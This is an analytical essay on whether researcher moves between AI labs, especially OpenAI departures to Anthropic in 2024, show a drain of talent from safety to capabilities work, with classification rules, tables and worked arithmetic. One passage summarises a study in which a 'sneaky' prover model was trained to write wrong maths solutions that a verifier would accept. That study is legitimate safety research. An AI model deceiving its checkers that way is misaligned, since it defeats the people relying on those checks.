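# Moves from AI capabilities work into safety work as evidence against a talent drain

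## The claim that hiring drains safety work, and what would count against it

The "talent drain" in artificial intelligence is the supposed movement of researchers from work on preventing harm from AI to work on making AI more powerful. People who worry about it blame competition between companies that recruit from one small pool of experts. People who doubt it point to researchers who went the other way, including several who left OpenAI for its rival Anthropic in 2024 and others who resigned from AI companies in 2026 and joined outside evaluators. Whether those moves count against the claim depends on what each person did before and after, and on exactly how the claim is defined.

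### Kinds of work, kinds of employer

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI models. Capabilities work is research or engineering that mainly aims to make models more powerful or useful. One example is pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Safety work mainly aims to prevent harm. It includes alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer) and risk assessment, such as testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

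The line between capabilities work and safety work is blurry in places. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay that advises against taking any job at a frontier lab, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers that people rate highly. The technique serves alignment, but it also made chatbots marketable. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* makes the same point about methods for inspecting models, which can help engineers turn those models into products. Sorting people by the main aim of their job works in most cases, though a few jobs will stay ambiguous.

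Safety-branded labs are companies that present safety as their founding purpose while also building advanced models. Examples include Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Independent safety organisations are nonprofits or public bodies that do safety work and sell no frontier model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has not accepted money from AI companies, though it uses a good deal of free model access. The British government's AI Security Institute, UK AISI, has more than 100 technical staff, including senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The independence of such organisations is limited because outside evaluators can test an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access. "You have to stay on their good side," the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan said in Axios' *The people testing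 AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

A researcher can change jobs in several ways that look alike in a headline. In a role switch, the person's main work changes from capabilities to safety or the reverse, with or without a new employer. In an employer switch, the person does the same kind of work at another organisation. In an exit, the person resigns and takes no job in either kind of work.

Equity makes some of these moves harder than others. Labs pay researchers partly in shares or rights to shares, which usually vest in instalments over some years, and someone who resigns early loses the unvested part. A rich rival can make up the loss. According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, Meta's 2025 offers to researchers at other labs included compensation for the equity they would forfeit. A nonprofit such as METR or a government institute has no shares to give and rarely has that kind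 of cash, so vesting probably deters researchers from moving there more than from joining a competing lab. Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on New York Magazine's interviews with eight former lab employees, reports that companies may let departing employees keep even their vested shares only if they promise not to disparage the company.

### Who makes the claim

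*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a scholarly version of this claim. The paper is about whether a country should try to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. It argues that fierce competition gives developers an incentive to put most of their human and AI labour into capabilities and fending off adversaries, which leaves less for safety research. It also argues that racing shortens the time researchers have to study systems at any given level of capability.

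Joe Benton, who was about to join METR, made much the same argument from the inside in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). He wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would hurt it too much. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites an economic model of this idea, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting the industry among more competitors shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. If the pool is growing instead, safety work can expand in absolute terms even as speed takes a larger share.

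These arguments are all about how companies divide their effort, and they can all hold even if no safety researcher changes jobs. A lab that fills nearly every new post with a capabilities researcher produces the same result.

The popular version of the claim blames poaching. Zero G Talent, a recruiter's blog, says that a talent war is thinning out safety work across the industry. Its examples include Joshua Gross and Andrew Tulloch, who left the start-up Thinking Machines Lab for Meta, and Daniel Gross, who left Safe Superintelligence, also for Meta. The blog credits them with designing the safety architecture of the firms they helped to found. But founding an AI company, even a safety-branded one, is not evidence of having done safety research. If a founder ran the business or built the models, their departure does not reduce the number of safety staff.

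Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) offers an explanation for why labs poach so hard. One researcher's improvement to a model reaches every user of that model, so a small edge in skill is worth a great deal. Hiring more people does not make up for that edge, because computing power limits how many large experiments a lab can run. For example, a lab might be able to run ten at a time, and a star would draw useful insights from three of them where a very good researcher would draw them from two. Hiring more very good researchers would still yield about two. Bids climb further when labs are in a race whose winner might take an enormous prize.

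This explains why labs bid for people who excel at capabilities work, but not why safety work would lose people. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) classed Noam Shazeer's move from Google to OpenAI and John Jumper's move from Google to Anthropic as genuine lab-to-lab defections. In both cases, the bidding moved a famous researcher from one frontier lab to another. Such bidding drains safety work only if safety researchers have the skills that capabilities teams want and accept their offers. The overlap between the two kinds of work makes the first condition plausible, but the second is an empirical question about particular people.

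Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* makes a related complaint, that industry pay is drawing researchers out of academic posts. A machine learning professor who joins a lab is a loss to academia, but is a loss to safety work only if the professor worked on safety.

### Four claims under one name

The claim that hiring drains safety work can mean at least four things, and evidence against one may not count against the others. Two quantities help distinguish them. Net flow is the number of role switches into safety work minus the number out of it over some period. Safety share is the fraction of research staff who work on safety, or of all staff where a source counts that way.

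| Claim | Would refute it | Would only weaken it | Irrelevant to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Existence:** labs hire some safety researchers into capabilities work | A complete record of moves with no such case in it | Proof that a well-known case was only an employer switch | Any number of moves into safety work |
| **Net flow:** more people switch out of safety work than into it | A full count in which switches in equal or exceed switches out | The same result from one lab or one short period | Employer switches and exits |
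| **Share:** safety staff are a shrinking fraction of the total | A steady or rising fraction | Growth in safety staff with no figure for total staff | A list of prominent people who moved, in either direction |
| **Cause:** competitive hiring produces the loss | Evidence that the same losses occur where rivals are not bidding | Leavers who give other reasons | A count of moves that says nothing about why people moved |

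One good case is enough to prove the existence claim, that hiring has drawn at least one person away from safety work. Disproving it would take an exhaustive search, so sensible critics don't dispute it.

Net flow into safety can be positive while safety's share of researchers falls, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose a hypothetical lab has 100 safety researchers and 900 capabilities researchers, a safety share of 10%. Ten people switch from capabilities to safety and nobody switches back, so net flow is plus ten. In the same year the lab hires 500 newcomers, all for capabilities. It now has 110 safety researchers out of 1,500, and the share has dropped to about 7.3%. If ten people instead switch out of safety, and the lab hires 60 newcomers for safety and 40 for capabilities, net flow is minus ten, but safety now has 150 people out of 1,100, or about 13.6%. In a fast-growing company,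 new hiring can have a much larger effect on the share than switching does. A positive net flow therefore doesn't show that safety is maintaining its share, and a falling share doesn't show that anyone left safety for capabilities.

The causal claim is the hardest to test because it concerns what would have happened without the bidding. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that the company's AGI safety staff had shrunk from about 30 to about 16, which he attributed to people "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products. If he was right, the loss was real, but rival recruiters did not cause most of it. That is evidence against the claim that rivals are poaching safety staff. It is much weaker evidence against the version in *Against racing to AGI*, whose defenders could reply that competition turned OpenAI towards products. Testing the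 causal claim therefore requires distinguishing between bidding for people and racing to ship models.

When one researcher leaves capabilities work for safety work, this refutes the statement that nobody ever makes such a move, but no proponent of the drain claims that. It doesn't affect the existence claim, which is about moves in the other direction. It changes net flow by one, and in the invented lab it raises the safety share from 10% to 10.1%. One person's reasons are little evidence about the causal claim. A longer list of such people is better evidence only if it is compared with an equally careful list of people who moved the other way. That second list is harder to compile, because a safety researcher who joins a pretraining team may have no reason to announce it.

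### Offsetting the drain and undercutting it

Critics can use departures from capabilities work in two arguments, and they often switch between them. In the first, called offsetting, they accept that the drain exists but argue that an opposite flow balances it. Testing this requires counting role switches or, better, full-time equivalents (one unit is one person working full time). In the second, called undercutting, they argue that competition for researchers does not pull people out of safety work, or even that it rewards companies that take safety seriously. This requires evidence about what attracts researchers and how employers respond, and it could succeed even if safety's share were falling for some unrelated reason.

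Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 and went to Anthropic to do "basically the same job", in the words of Fortune (2024). The move does not offset a drain, because he was already a safety researcher. It does have some force as an attempt to undercut the drain claim. Fortune took it as a sign that a demonstrated commitment to safety may help a company win talent. If so, competition for staff would give labs a reason to fund safety work. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) allows for a related profit motive, where customers or the fear of regulation demand safe products, but predicts that fierce competition will distort the calculation.

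The strength of the undercutting argument depends on whether a lab that loses safety researchers over its conduct responds by spending more on safety, which the Leike case doesn't establish. The lab could also change nothing, particularly if it can still hire the capabilities researchers it wants. The much-cited flow of engineers to Anthropic, which Nolan (2025) called a one-sided talent war in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, doesn't establish a gain for safety either, since every one of those engineers could be working on a more powerful model.

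### Lilian Weng

Lilian Weng's career moved in the direction the drain claim describes. She was head of safety systems at OpenAI until 2024, WIRED reports, and was vice-president of research and safety when she announced her resignation, according to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*. She then co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati and others, in February 2025 according to Neowin's *Thinking Machines Lab CTO Barret Zoph returns to OpenAI in surprise move*. She stepped down in mid-2026, and within days she was reported to be rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*.

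That phrase refers to AI helping to build better AI. In its full form, as The Information defines it, a system could develop the next generation without human researchers. OpenAI pursues this openly. Willison (2026) joked in September that the company was having an "RSI day" after two of its publications discussed the subject at once. This is mainly capabilities work, but the reports do not list Weng's duties, and someone with her background could conceivably spend part of her time making the process safe.

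Weng's case is poor evidence that competitive hiring pulled her out of safety, though it is good evidence for the existence claim if the description of her new job is right. OpenAI recruited her from a start-up that had just rushed out its first open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), well over a year after she left her old safety post. She said she left the start-up because of illness. The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health* quotes her saying that the stress and workload had gone "beyond what my health can sustain physically", and reports that she wanted something more predictable and narrower in scope. Meta and OpenAI were offering large pay packages, and 13 of the start-up's 42 founding members had left by May, but there is no record of whether such an offer influenced Weng. OpenAI had also filled the safety post she gave up in 2024 by appointing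 Johannes Heidecke, a colleague who had joined as a safety analyst three years earlier.

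## Which moves count: the 2024 departures from OpenAI to Anthropic, person by person

Several of the OpenAI researchers who went to Anthropic in 2024 had worked on controlling very capable AI, while one had helped run the team that prepared models for ChatGPT. Anthropic hires for both kinds of work, so whether a move counts for or against a talent drain depends on what that person did before and after.

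### Counting by work instead of employer

A workable rule is to compare a person's main work in the year before a move with their main work in the year after. Main work is whatever takes up more than half of their working time. The comparison has four possible outcomes, each with a fixed effect on net flow into safety.

| | Safety work after | Capabilities work after |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety work before** | Safety to safety (0) | Switch out of safety (−1) |
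| **Capabilities work before** | Switch into safety (+1) | Capabilities to capabilities (0) |

A transfer within a company counts the same way as a move between companies. If the person's old or new work is unknown, the move stays unclassified. Filling the gap from the employer's reputation would mean assuming that everyone Anthropic hires is safety staff. The investment firm SignalFire's widely quoted ratios compare how many engineers move between pairs of labs. They don't help classify these moves because they track employers rather than duties.

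Some projects make a model both safer and more useful. Such a project is capabilities work if the team would have called it a success had the model become more useful but no safer.

One OpenAI project is easy to classify as safety work because the team gave up some correct answers to get answers people could check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained one language model, the prover, to solve grade-school maths problems and a smaller one, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. The prover's task was to be helpful in some runs and, in others, to be "sneaky", which meant writing a wrong solution that the verifier would accept. Over successive rounds the verifier became harder to fool, and people working under time pressure became better at judging the helpful solutions. However, a prover trained only to reach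 correct answers got more of them right.

### Work that is hard to classify

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is more difficult. It starts from a pretrained model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Engineers have the model write several answers to the same request, and people say which answer they prefer. The engineers then use many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. They fit the scores so that the predicted chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

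1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance. In the last stage, the original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. Engineers usually penalize drifting too far from the original model, because training can otherwise produce strange text that happens to score well.

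Both alignment researchers and product teams use this technique. Jan Leike prototyped it as an alignment researcher at DeepMind, according to his biography from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He later helped develop ChatGPT. John Schulman co-led OpenAI's post-training team. Post-training is the stage after pretraining in which developers use methods like this one to turn a raw model into a product. Under the rule, Leike's prototype at DeepMind was safety work, and the product team's use of the technique was mainly capabilities work.

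This is a little uncomfortable, since two people running nearly identical code could end up in different categories. The critics of technical safety research discussed earlier would say that only the effect matters, and that the effect was to make chatbots sell. They may be right about the effect, but the drain claim is about where researchers' labour goes, and counting labour can't show whether it did any good.

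OpenAI's superalignment team, which Leike led with Ilya Sutskever, worked on a weakness in this technique. The technique depends on people judging a model's behaviour, which they won't be able to do reliably once models far exceed them (OpenAI, *Virtual Event*, 2024). In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and Kirchner (2024) studied a stand-in for this problem by having a weak model supervise a strong one. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability, and with an adjusted training method it came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks. That was much better than its teacher, though not as good as it could have been with good labels. The work could also be seen as capabilities research. The paper's subtitle is "Eliciting Strong Capabilities with Weak Supervision", and a method that gets a model's full ability out of it when nobody can check the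 answers would be worth a lot commercially. But the team's stated goal was to align superhuman models, which is enough to make it safety work under the rule.

Interpretability raises a similar problem. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) studied individual neurons, the small units inside a model whose combined activity produces its output. They gave GPT-4 passages of text and a record of how strongly a neuron had responded to each word, and had it write a short guess at what the neuron detected. They then used the guess to simulate the neuron's responses to text, and scored the guess by how closely these matched the real ones.

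Interpretability findings can also help improve products, but the people who do this research usually describe it as safety work. Anthropic calls it one of its longest-term research bets on AI safety, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) reviews the field in terms of what it offers safety. Labs benefit from the safety label, so it is better to classify a team by what it does with its findings, if anyone has described that. Otherwise, it is reasonable to count a dedicated interpretability team as safety by default.

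The neuron project was also an early case of using AI to automate alignment research, because GPT-4 did work that a person would otherwise have done by hand. Researchers now aim for systems that carry out much of the research themselves. A system that can design and run alignment experiments could probably do the same for pretraining, and Lilian Weng's reported new field at OpenAI, AI that helps to build better AI, needs much the same technology. A sensible division would count building a general-purpose AI researcher as capabilities work, and applying one to alignment questions, or working out when to trust its results, as safety work. Someone who does both would be classified by where they spend most of their time, though outsiders can rarely find that out.

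These doubts affect the count only for people whose work changed when they moved, which in the 2024 group mainly means Schulman. If a sceptic reclassifies weak-to-strong generalisation as capabilities work, a researcher who did it at OpenAI and continued it at Anthropic counts as moving from capabilities to capabilities instead of from safety to safety, and neither kind of move changes the net flow.

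### How many safety researchers OpenAI lost

The best-known figure for the losses comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, who estimated in August 2024 that only about 16 of the company's roughly 30 AGI safety staff remained. That is a loss of about 14 people, or 47%. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, named eight of those who left: Schulman, Todor Markov, Yuri Burda, Steven Bills, Jonathan Uesato, Jeffrey Wu, Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner.

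Sutskever and Leike had left in May. *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) adds three earlier departures: Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI reportedly fired for leaking information. That makes 13 names, close to the 14 that Kokotajlo's figures imply, although Goldman does not give the list Kokotajlo used.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and believed in its scientific approach to risk. The spokesperson called rigorous debate about risks crucial and said OpenAI would keep engaging with governments and others, but the reply did not confirm or dispute the numbers.

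Kokotajlo's estimate is useful but narrower than the headline figure of nearly half suggests. He had left OpenAI four months earlier, so he must have learned of the later departures from other people. He was also describing how many members of an existing group remained. If OpenAI had hired five new AGI safety researchers over the summer, "16 left out of 30" would still be correct, but 21 people would be doing the work. His group also excluded OpenAI staff who worked on the safety of current models. And the estimate covers only departures from OpenAI, so it doesn't show how many of the 14 who left gave up safety work.

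### The moves, one by one

The table below applies the rule to Leike, Schulman, the seven others on Goldman's list and Durk Kingma, an OpenAI co-founder who joined Anthropic in 2024.

| Person | Main work before | Destination | Main work after | Reason given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Jan Leike** | Co-led superalignment | Anthropic, May 2024 | Leads alignment research | Disagreed with OpenAI's leaders over priorities | Safety to safety |
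| **John Schulman** | Co-led post-training | Anthropic, August 2024; Mira Murati's start-up, early 2025 | Alignment at Anthropic; start-up role not established | Wanted to focus on alignment and do hands-on work | Switch into safety, for about five months |
| **Durk Kingma** | Research at Google | Anthropic, October 2024 | Not established | Agreed with Anthropic's approach | Not established |
| **Jan Hendrik Kirchner** | Superalignment | Anthropic | Alignment and model safety | Not established | Safety to safety |
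| **Collin Burns** | Superalignment | Anthropic, December 2024 | Technical staff, duties not established | Not established | Probably safety to safety |
| **Jeffrey Wu** | Interpretability and superalignment | Anthropic, by January 2025 | Not established | Not established | Probably safety to safety |
| **Todor Markov** | AGI safety, by Goldman's account | Anthropic, by April 2025 | Researcher, field not established | Lost faith in OpenAI's charter | Not established |
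| **Steven Bills** | Interpretability | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| **Yuri Burda** | Worked on a superalignment project | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| **Jonathan Uesato** | AGI safety, by Goldman's account | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

Kirchner is the easiest of the less famous cases to classify, because his kind of work stayed the same. His prover-verifier paper came from OpenAI's "Superalignment Games team", and Foresight Institute's *Jan Kirchner* describes him as a researcher at Anthropic who focuses on alignment and model safety.

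Classifying Burns's move takes more inference. OpenAI's *Weak to Strong Generalization* (2024) describes him as a superalignment researcher. Hansen reports for MeriTalk that Burns's LinkedIn profile has him joining Anthropic's technical staff in December 2024, but "member of technical staff" can describe almost any research or engineering job at a lab. Burns's website lists his papers but gives neither an employer nor a reason for leaving OpenAI. The best clue to his new duties is that Leike had by then set up a team at Anthropic on weak-to-strong generalisation, the subject of the paper on which Burns was first author. Burns probably joined to work on that, though nobody seems to have confirmed it publicly.

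In 2026, the US Commerce Department chose Burns to head its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still onboarding. Hansen, citing the Washington Post, writes that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The appointment suggests that people in government saw him as a safety specialist. This fits the view that his move from OpenAI to Anthropic was from one safety job to another, but doesn't prove it.

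Wu worked with Bills on the neuron project and co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists Wu at Anthropic and notes that Wu's work on the paper came before the move. This shows that Wu had joined Anthropic by January 2025, but the paper is not evidence of what Wu does there. It also lists Saunders at METR, so not every safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 ended up at another lab.

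Markov gave the fullest account of his grievances with OpenAI. In April 2025, 12 former employees asked a court to consider their brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) identifies Markov as a researcher at Anthropic and quotes from his declaration. He had come to see OpenAI's charter, which promised to put AGI safety research first, as a "smoke screen" that attracted idealistic staff without restraining the company. This may explain why he left, but it doesn't show what he does at Anthropic, where a researcher with the same views could be training the next model. Wu also signed the brief, but it argued against OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit business, so it is weak evidence of why anyone resigned the year before.

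Bills, Burda and Uesato have to stay unclassified because Goldman gives no destinations for them. Bills ran many of the experiments in the neuron project. Burda co-wrote the prover-verifier paper, and a footnote in it indicates that he and Leike had left OpenAI by the time it came out in July 2024. One paper is weak evidence of Burda's main work, so even his old role is uncertain.

Kingma left OpenAI in 2018, spent the following years at Google and joined Anthropic in October 2024, so his move wasn't a 2024 departure from OpenAI. He was known for research on generative models and didn't say which Anthropic team he was joining. If he went into safety work, his move counts as a switch from Google.

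People who gave no reason for leaving were not necessarily content. Fortune (2024) reported that few leavers other than Leike spoke up, and that an important reason was an unusual non-disparagement clause under which critics could lose their OpenAI equity. Vox exposed the clause in May 2024, before most of the people in the table resigned, so it probably explains the silence of earlier leavers better than theirs.

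Even with these gaps, the table shows that the group's contribution to net flow into safety was between minus six and plus two. It was plus two if Schulman and Kingma both switched into safety and everybody else stayed in it. It was minus six if Burns, Wu, Markov, Bills, Burda and Uesato all went into capabilities work, Schulman was already a safety researcher, and Kingma never became one. The lower figure is very unlikely given who these people are, and a fair guess is between zero and plus one. Seven of the ten people certainly joined Anthropic, but most of the seven were already safety researchers, so their joining was not a large movement into safety.

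### John Schulman

Schulman has the best claim to a switch into safety. According to his Stanford HAI biography, he led the creation of ChatGPT and then, from 2022 to 2024, co-led the post-training team, which developed models for ChatGPT and for OpenAI's business customers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*, credits the chatbot's release with starting an AI arms race. Post-training includes some safety work, such as teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a team that produces the models a company sells is mainly doing capabilities work.

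In his resignation note, he said he was going to Anthropic to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. According to his biography from his time there, he researched how to align large language models, with an interest in scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise models on tasks too hard for them to check directly) and in better written specifications of how a model should behave. So as far as anyone can tell from outside, his work did change.

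When OpenAI set up a safety and security committee in May 2024, after Leike had resigned, it listed Schulman as head of alignment science, which may be why he appears on a list of departed safety researchers. He had held the title for about three months when he left in August, well short of half of the preceding year, so his move still counts as a switch into safety under the rule. But he had made most of that switch while still at OpenAI. He changed employers to continue alignment work and, by his own account, to manage less.

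Silicon Republic's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival Anthropic* (2024) quotes Schulman denying that he was leaving for lack of support and saying that company leaders were "very committed to investing in this area". Leike, by contrast, wrote in May that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities for some time and had reached a breaking point.

Both men could have been sincere. Leike complained about resources for a team that worked on future systems, whereas Schulman may have been thinking of his own area or of what the leaders had told him they would spend. As a co-founder on good terms with his colleagues, Schulman also had reasons to be tactful. Still, anyone who cites him as a researcher driven out by OpenAI's neglect of safety has to disregard his own statement about it and has no other testimony to rely on.

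Schulman then left Anthropic after about five months. In February 2025, Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup* that he was going to the company later known as Thinking Machines Lab. Neither his reason for leaving nor his new role was clear at the time. The company later released its own model, so capabilities work seems more likely, although a co-founder of OpenAI could presumably have chosen to work on alignment there.

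If the guess is right, Schulman counts as plus one in 2024 and minus one in 2025, so a tally that stops in December 2024 includes a gain that was gone by the following spring. His stay at Anthropic gave safety work about 0.4 of a person-year. That is valuable from someone of his ability, but it is only slight evidence against a claim about where a whole industry's researchers are going.

### Does a safety-to-safety move leave the total unchanged?

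Leike's old and new jobs are both well documented. Lazzaro (2024) reported in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* that Leike told his followers he was joining Anthropic to "continue the superalignment mission", with a new team working on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research. His move shifted one safety researcher from OpenAI to Anthropic and left the total across the two companies unchanged, leaving aside whom either of them hired afterwards.

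His new team was not made up entirely of people new to safety work either. Data Phoenix relayed a report that researchers already working on scalable oversight at Anthropic would come under him as the team formed. He was also advertising for recruits. Any who came from capabilities work would count as switches into safety, but each would be a separate move to trace.

The inference therefore holds for headcount. It is weaker for the amount of safety research done, because that depends on what Leike would have done if he had stayed at OpenAI or if Anthropic had not been hiring. Defenders of the moves can reply that he might have had less computing power or might have given up safety research altogether. In either case, Anthropic would have preserved some safety work that would otherwise have been lost, even though no one changed roles.

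The part of this reply about computing power has decent support in OpenAI's case. When OpenAI created the superalignment team in July 2023, it pledged 20% of the computing power it then had to the problem, aiming to solve it within four years. Lazzaro cites reporting by a Fortune colleague, Jeremy Kahn, that the team never received the resources it was promised. Leike concluded that management had no intention of providing them.

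There is no corresponding figure for the computing power his new team received at Anthropic, so nobody can say how much better off it was. The difference could matter more than a few extra staff. Suppose, for illustration, that a team's output rises with the square root of its computing power. Doubling the computing power would then raise output by about 41%, which for a team of ten is like adding four people. If Anthropic's team had no more computing power than OpenAI's, there would be no gain.

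There is less evidence that people like Leike would have left safety work if they had stayed at OpenAI. Staying did not necessarily mean moving to product work. Kokotajlo told Goldman that after the superalignment team dissolved, some of its remaining members moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. Dan Mossing, a co-author of the neuron paper, leads OpenAI's interpretability team and describes its approach as aimed at making models safer, according to MATS's *Dan Mossing*. But in October 2024 Miles Brundage said that OpenAI was disbanding the AGI Readiness team he led and moving its staff to other teams. Fortune (2024) noted that he did not say how most of them were being reassigned. Some may well have ended up in capabilities work without changing employer.

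The former employees who joined the Musk case said that OpenAI's mission was central to their decision to work there, The Decoder reports. People with that motive seem more likely to resign than to accept a product job. But they could have resigned and joined a nonprofit, as Saunders did when he went to METR, and then Anthropic's offer would not have prevented a loss to safety work.

Suppose five researchers moved from safety work at OpenAI to safety work at Anthropic, and each had a 20% chance of leaving the field if Anthropic had not been hiring. Anthropic's jobs then kept the equivalent of one full-time researcher in safety work on average. If the chance was 5%, they kept a quarter of one. The reply therefore depends almost entirely on these probabilities, which nobody has measured.

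Counting a researcher whom Anthropic kept in safety work as a switch into it would also inflate net flow. That person did not switch out, so the number of switches out is already lower, and adding a switch in would count the same benefit twice. Retention does support the separate argument that competition between labs, which can pull people out of safety work, can also reduce the drain by keeping them there.

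Records of the offers these researchers turned down would be the best evidence for the reply. A safety researcher who chose Anthropic over a capabilities job at Meta is a much better example of retention than one who chose it over METR. It would also help to know what OpenAI's roughly 16 remaining AGI safety researchers were working on a year later, provided they resembled the people who left. If half of them had drifted into product work, the people who left would probably have faced similar pressure had they stayed. Computing power is best measured by how much each safety team used per researcher before and after the moves, since the superalignment pledge shows how little an announced share can mean. Counting published papers is a poor substitute for any of this. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research about AGI risks, so someone who moved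 to Anthropic could have published more without doing more work.

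## Joining a safety-branded lab is not the same as doing safety work

Most people who join Anthropic have too little public information about them to classify individually. Commentators therefore tend to count anyone who joins the company as having moved into safety. The assumption goes back to 2021, when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. According to Nolan, they were reportedly worried that OpenAI was scaling up its technology quickly and without enough safeguards.

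### The jobs Anthropic's founders left

The group that left OpenAI for Anthropic came from several parts of the company, and only a few of its members had been doing safety research.

| Person | Work at OpenAI | Likely category |
|---|---|---|
| **Chris Olah** | Led the interpretability team | Safety |
| **Tom Henighan** | Technical staff on a safety team | Safety |
| **Daniela Amodei** | Vice-president overseeing the safety and policy teams | Management, partly of safety |
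| **Dario Amodei** | Vice-president of research, after leading AI safety | Mixed |
| **Tom Brown** | Led the engineering of GPT-3 | Capabilities |
| **Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan** | Research on scaling laws, Kaplan as a consultant | Capabilities |
| **Jack Clark, Danny Hernandez and Amanda Askell** | Policy team, which Clark directed | Neither |

GPT-3 was a large language model that OpenAI built before ChatGPT. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how much a model improves as its developers add parameters, data and computing power. Dario Amodei is the hardest to classify as a safety or capabilities researcher, because he had built several of OpenAI's long-term safety teams and had also led much of its capabilities research.

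OpenAI's main alignment team, then called Reflection, had seven members at the end of 2020. None of the seven went straight to Anthropic, and four were still at OpenAI well after Anthropic's founders left. Paul Christiano, who led the team, left to work independently.

Some people who followed these events think this count is misleading. They say a sizeable group had joined OpenAI because they cared about safety, and worked there in many roles, including engineering. Many of them disagreed with the company's leaders and left around the same time, some for Anthropic and others for Redwood Research, an alignment research nonprofit. That may well be true, and it makes Anthropic's founding look more like an exodus of worried people. But it concerns their motives for working at OpenAI, and an engineer who helped train GPT-3 out of concern about AI risk was still doing capabilities work.

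Anthropic was open that it would do both safety and capabilities work. At its launch it called itself an AI safety and research company and invited applications from people who wanted to combine safety research with scaling up models.

When a group moves between labs, its effect on net flow is the number who do safety work afterwards minus the number who did it before. Suppose 100 engineers go from OpenAI to Anthropic. If 10 of them worked on safety before and 15 do afterwards, net flow is plus five. If Anthropic's reputation instead attracts more people already in the field, so that 30 worked on safety before and 25 do afterwards, net flow is minus five, even though Anthropic gained more safety researchers than in the first case. A safety reputation could therefore make a lab's hiring look better for the field than it is.

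### SignalFire's ratios

SignalFire's *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) is the usual source for figures on Anthropic's ability to attract and keep staff. Engineers were 8 times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and for Google DeepMind the ratio was nearly 11 to 1. Anthropic also kept 80% of its employees through their second year, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI.

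SignalFire's software tracks the careers of more than 650 million people. The firm took the retention figures from public LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and don't always update. The ratios between labs presumably come from similar data.

Neither the retention rates nor the ratios take account of people's duties, and the retention rates cover all employees, including sales staff. The best guide to who counts as an engineer in the ratios is SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025), published three months later. That report defined engineers by job title, including software, infrastructure, data and machine learning engineers, and left out ambiguous titles. If SignalFire used the same definition in May, the ratios count an engineer who builds tests for dangerous behaviour the same as one who makes Claude better at writing code. Some safety researchers may not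 be counted at all, because their title is "research scientist" or the catch-all "member of technical staff".

The retention figures are also limited to people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. The company was young then, and its early recruits may have been unusually committed. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautions that small headcounts and short histories make retention at Anthropic and OpenAI hard to assess.

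SignalFire also has ties to Anthropic. In July 2025 it published *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate*, an admiring article that it prepared with Nick Lewis. Lewis runs Anthropic's recruiting for sales and related jobs and has a profile page on SignalFire's website. These ties are no reason to think the numbers are wrong, but other firms' data would be a useful check on them.

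### Counts, rates and company size

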